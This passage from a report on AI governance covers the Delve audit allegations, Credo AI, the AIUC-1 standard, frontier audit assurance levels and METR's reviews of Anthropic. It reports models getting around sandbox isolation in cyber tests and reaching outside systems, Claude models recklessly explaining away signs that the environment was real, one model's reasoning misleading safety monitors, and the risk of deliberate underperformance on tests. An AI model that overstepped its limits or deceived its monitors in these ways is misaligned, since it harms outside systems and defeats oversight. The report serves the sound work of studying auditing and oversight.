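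Since then the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November client alert, reports that the department also has more money and staff and a new research division. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and tells companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October Levine said publicly that his AI strategy would emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. If the department starts asking for evidence, employers with good records will be able to respond faster, and those whose audits used random scores will have to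 explain why.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software for security and privacy compliance. Its customers mostly want a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm attests to a company's security measures. The accusations against Delve describe how compliance software could fail completely while its customers appeared to comply. They are not evidence about Credo AI, which is in a different business.

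In March 2026 an anonymous writer who works for a Delve customer published the accusations, saying that staff at other customers had helped. deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company drafted the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without a real examination. The accusers used audit reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet, and by their count 493 of 494 were nearly identical. According to the same writer, Delve denied the accusations when customers asked and blamed jealous competitors. The account is anonymous and openly hostile, so it is not proof, but it describes the product in unusual detail.

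In that account, the customer could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work. The platform supplied ten standard risks, policies describing measures the company did not have, and completed minutes for board meetings that had never taken place, and the customer could accept each with a click. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor.

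If the allegations are true, the independent audits of Delve's customers added nothing to anyone's exposure. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they audit can share an interest in looking rigorous, and that a ceremonial audit contributes little to Δ.

The customer in this story shared some of the blame. The writer admits that the company knew its policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway because nobody had time to rewrite them. It wanted the certificate so it could sell to larger companies. Several of its laptops also lacked disk encryption, but the writer says Delve still signed off on its compliance with US health-privacy law. An auditor who asked to see the laptops would have discovered the missing encryption.

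## Do governance platforms reach the risks of frontier models?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, pose different risks from a loan model that might turn down creditworthy people. People could use a frontier model to plan a biological attack or break into computer systems. The model could also act against the intentions of its developer or user, including while the developer is still testing it or using it internally. Most of Credo AI's customers are deployers, so its software usually comes into use after a developer has trained, tested and released the model.

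### Credo AI's case for starting with the deployer

On the web page for its October conference in New York, *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, Credo AI says that frontier developers have not worked out how to govern what their systems do "because that isn't a research problem, it's an enterprise one". On this view, people will trust AI only if the businesses that use it can take responsibility for everything their models can do.

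This argument has some merit, because a model that behaved well in its developer's tests can still do damage if a bank connects it to the payment system and lets it act without approval, and the bank chooses those permissions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Frontier AI Auditing*, although they want outside scrutiny to start with developers. They write that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm inside an agent that chains many actions together.

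A deployer's rules cover only its own uses of a model. Someone planning a cyberattack has little reason to choose a bank's closely monitored chatbot over a general-purpose one. When a developer tests an unreleased model, there is no deployer to set rules.

Credo AI discussed an incident of that kind in a blog post on 22 September 2026. In August, OpenAI had disclosed that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Credo AI responded by adding AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its platform. The standard is an odd fit because it is used to certify agents that organisations deploy, while the OpenAI models escaped from a developer's internal tests.

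### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, lists three types of evidence: adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave; technical controls, which reviewers check in the code; and written policies.

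A company first chooses which agents to certify, usually starting with those that have the most autonomy or the most sensitive data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says AIUC's staff then look for gaps and help the company fix them, and that the whole process takes four to eight weeks. An outside auditor also examines the company. BSI, a British certifier, says it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified. AIUC updates the standard every quarter and repeats the technical tests quarterly between annual audits.

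An adversarial test goes much further than a questionnaire. A company cannot get its agent through the test by writing a policy, and the test covers the agent's tools and permissions as well as its model.

The controls closest to frontier risks are looser. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises them as a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse. Read literally, this wording could let a company satisfy either control with a document alone. Documents could also satisfy the requirements for a transparency policy and a repository of model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models. An auditor may ask for more, and the quarterly updates may have tightened the wording. The "or document" option probably exists because a deployer that rents a frontier model depends on the developer's guardrails and can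 do little more than describe them.

AIUC also has a commercial interest in certification, since it publishes the standard, finds the gaps and helps to close them. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC raised $15 million from investors who included Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders. AIUC ties certification to insurance through Lloyd's of London. Zeno.FM presents this as a safeguard because an insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test it properly. That reasoning works well for an agent that gives customers the wrong refund, but less well for catastrophes, because policy limits would leave the insurer with only a small part of the loss.

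### What an auditor of a frontier developer needs to see

Brundage and colleagues focus their proposal on developers and exclude companies that only deploy models, because developers control what the models can do and how they behave. They argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model the company uses. They still want deployment-level checks in high-risk settings, as one layer among several.

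They propose that outside experts with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They consider public information insufficient, partly because developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally. Developers also have good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers. And a capable model might deliberately perform badly on a test, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

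The auditor also has to look beyond one model. A developer has many versions at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an accurate audit of the flagship could still miss the developer's riskiest system. Even for a single model, adding a tool or relaxing a filter can make earlier findings out of date.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view as of January 2026.

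| Level | Typical access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of testing through an API, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper system access, internal records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
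| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models, relevant decisions and staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including of hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

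The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1, where auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. Most outside evaluators had even less access, often only that of an ordinary user. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

These prices are far more than a bank would pay to vet one supplier, but a single audit could serve all of a developer's customers. The bigger worry is that auditors could depend on a few large clients for their income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors failed to prevent disaster, as warnings of this risk. They also fear that frontier audits could become a checkbox exercise, the same complaint critics make about compliance software.

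The two sides are more closely connected than their arguments suggest. Two of the paper's co-authors work at AIUC, and another, Dean Ball, spoke at Credo AI's 2025 summit. Others work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models and would benefit from wider access. The paper notes that co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### Deeper access at one developer

Non-public information can help outside reviewers assess a developer's risk claims, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR had seen additional internal material and found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

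By November METR had much more access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. This time METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A bank that stored the public report on its governance platform, with the date and the approver's name, would still not have had the internal data needed to make that judgement.

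Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered.

Other engagements have been much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers who see only that METR "reviewed" a report cannot tell which kind of review it was, which is a good argument for stating the assurance level.

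### Few independent checks on the other developers

Anthropic is unusual in allowing this much scrutiny. Most developers' public promises are in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without solving new scientific problems.

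A study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the written commitments of 12 companies, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. Seven of the 12 scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to say whether a company has broken a promise.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its seven reviewers used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and gave no company a grade above C+. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Internal use of models received even less attention. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it said this testing finished only after a period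 of broad use within the company.

The index relies on public information and companies' answers to a survey, and the institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index, SaferAI and *Frontier AI Auditing* are also not fully separate sources. The index borrows SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks, and two SaferAI researchers and one of the index's reviewers helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be, though anyone can read the frameworks and check the scores.

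### Claude models in real systems

The cybersecurity tests that went wrong at Anthropic can be used to compare what a registry, a platform inside the developer, and an auditor could each contribute. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during these tests, and in September it published a longer account that added a fourth. In each test, the model was given a fictional scenario and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.

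A customer's registry could have shown almost nothing before Anthropic disclosed the problem. Customers had no reason to register two of the four models, because one was for internal research and the other was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved during training). A bank using a third, Claude Opus 4.7, could have listed it, but the entry would not have shown the problem. After the disclosure, the bank could have used the registry to find every product it had built on that model, then checked which of them could reach the internet.

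A platform inside Anthropic could have done more by listing the testing partner as a supplier and requiring proof, before each test, that the environment was cut off from the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so this ordinary control might have prevented them, depending on what counted as proof. A statement from the partner would have been wrong, but trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment would have exposed the mistake. Running such a check is security work, which Credo AI treats as a separate discipline from governance.

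Better tracking might also have helped OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach in July. Governance software can give each alert an owner and a deadline. A company that overlooks alerts may also overlook overdue tasks, but a manager or auditor could at least see them.

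Registries and workflows do not explain why a model behaved as it did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude apparently mistook real targets for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changed the evidence the models saw, and examined their internal activity. The researchers concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did little to change the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

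Anthropic also found that a new set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitors too. A governance platform that stored this reasoning as evidence would have recorded the same false claim.

Anthropic's own researchers found all this without an outside auditor, but they needed access to models and records that a customer does not have. The prospect of outside scrutiny also helped. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, which led them to the fourth incident. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity.

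For now, readers have to take Anthropic's word that the search was thorough and the new explanation is right. An auditor can test both claims. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

### Separate duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act also separates developers from deployers. Companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for very large-scale harm, have their own legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues explain that these companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and information security.

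A bank that builds a customer-service agent on such a model does not normally take on the developer's duties. If it uses AI for something high-risk, such as credit scoring, it has the deployer's duties instead. Credo AI's intake questionnaires, policy packs and supplier portal mainly help with deployers' duties. A developer could use similar software to organise its evidence for the AI Office, but it would still have to test its models for dangerous capabilities and secure them.

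California's SB 53 comes closer to addressing internal use, because it requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover it. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a framework that relies on phrases such as "may consider" is hard to violate.

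No frontier developer is publicly known to use Credo AI for its own model safety work. The 2026 summit page lists staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Anthropic's head of safeguards, as speakers from the previous year, not as customers. The customers named in Credo AI's funding announcement and on its sales page, such as Mastercard and McKinsey, do not develop frontier models. Microsoft develops models, but its integration with Credo AI is for organisations building applications on Microsoft's service. Credo AI could have private contracts with developers, since software companies rarely publish full customer lists.

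Deployers could still use these platforms to pressure developers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier audits when buying AI, and a bank could ask for the same through its supplier portal, including the assurance level and the exact model version the auditor examined. They also propose that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and governance software could track these conditions well. If a supplier replaced the model inside the bank's agent, the platform could warn the bank that the audit on file covered the old one.
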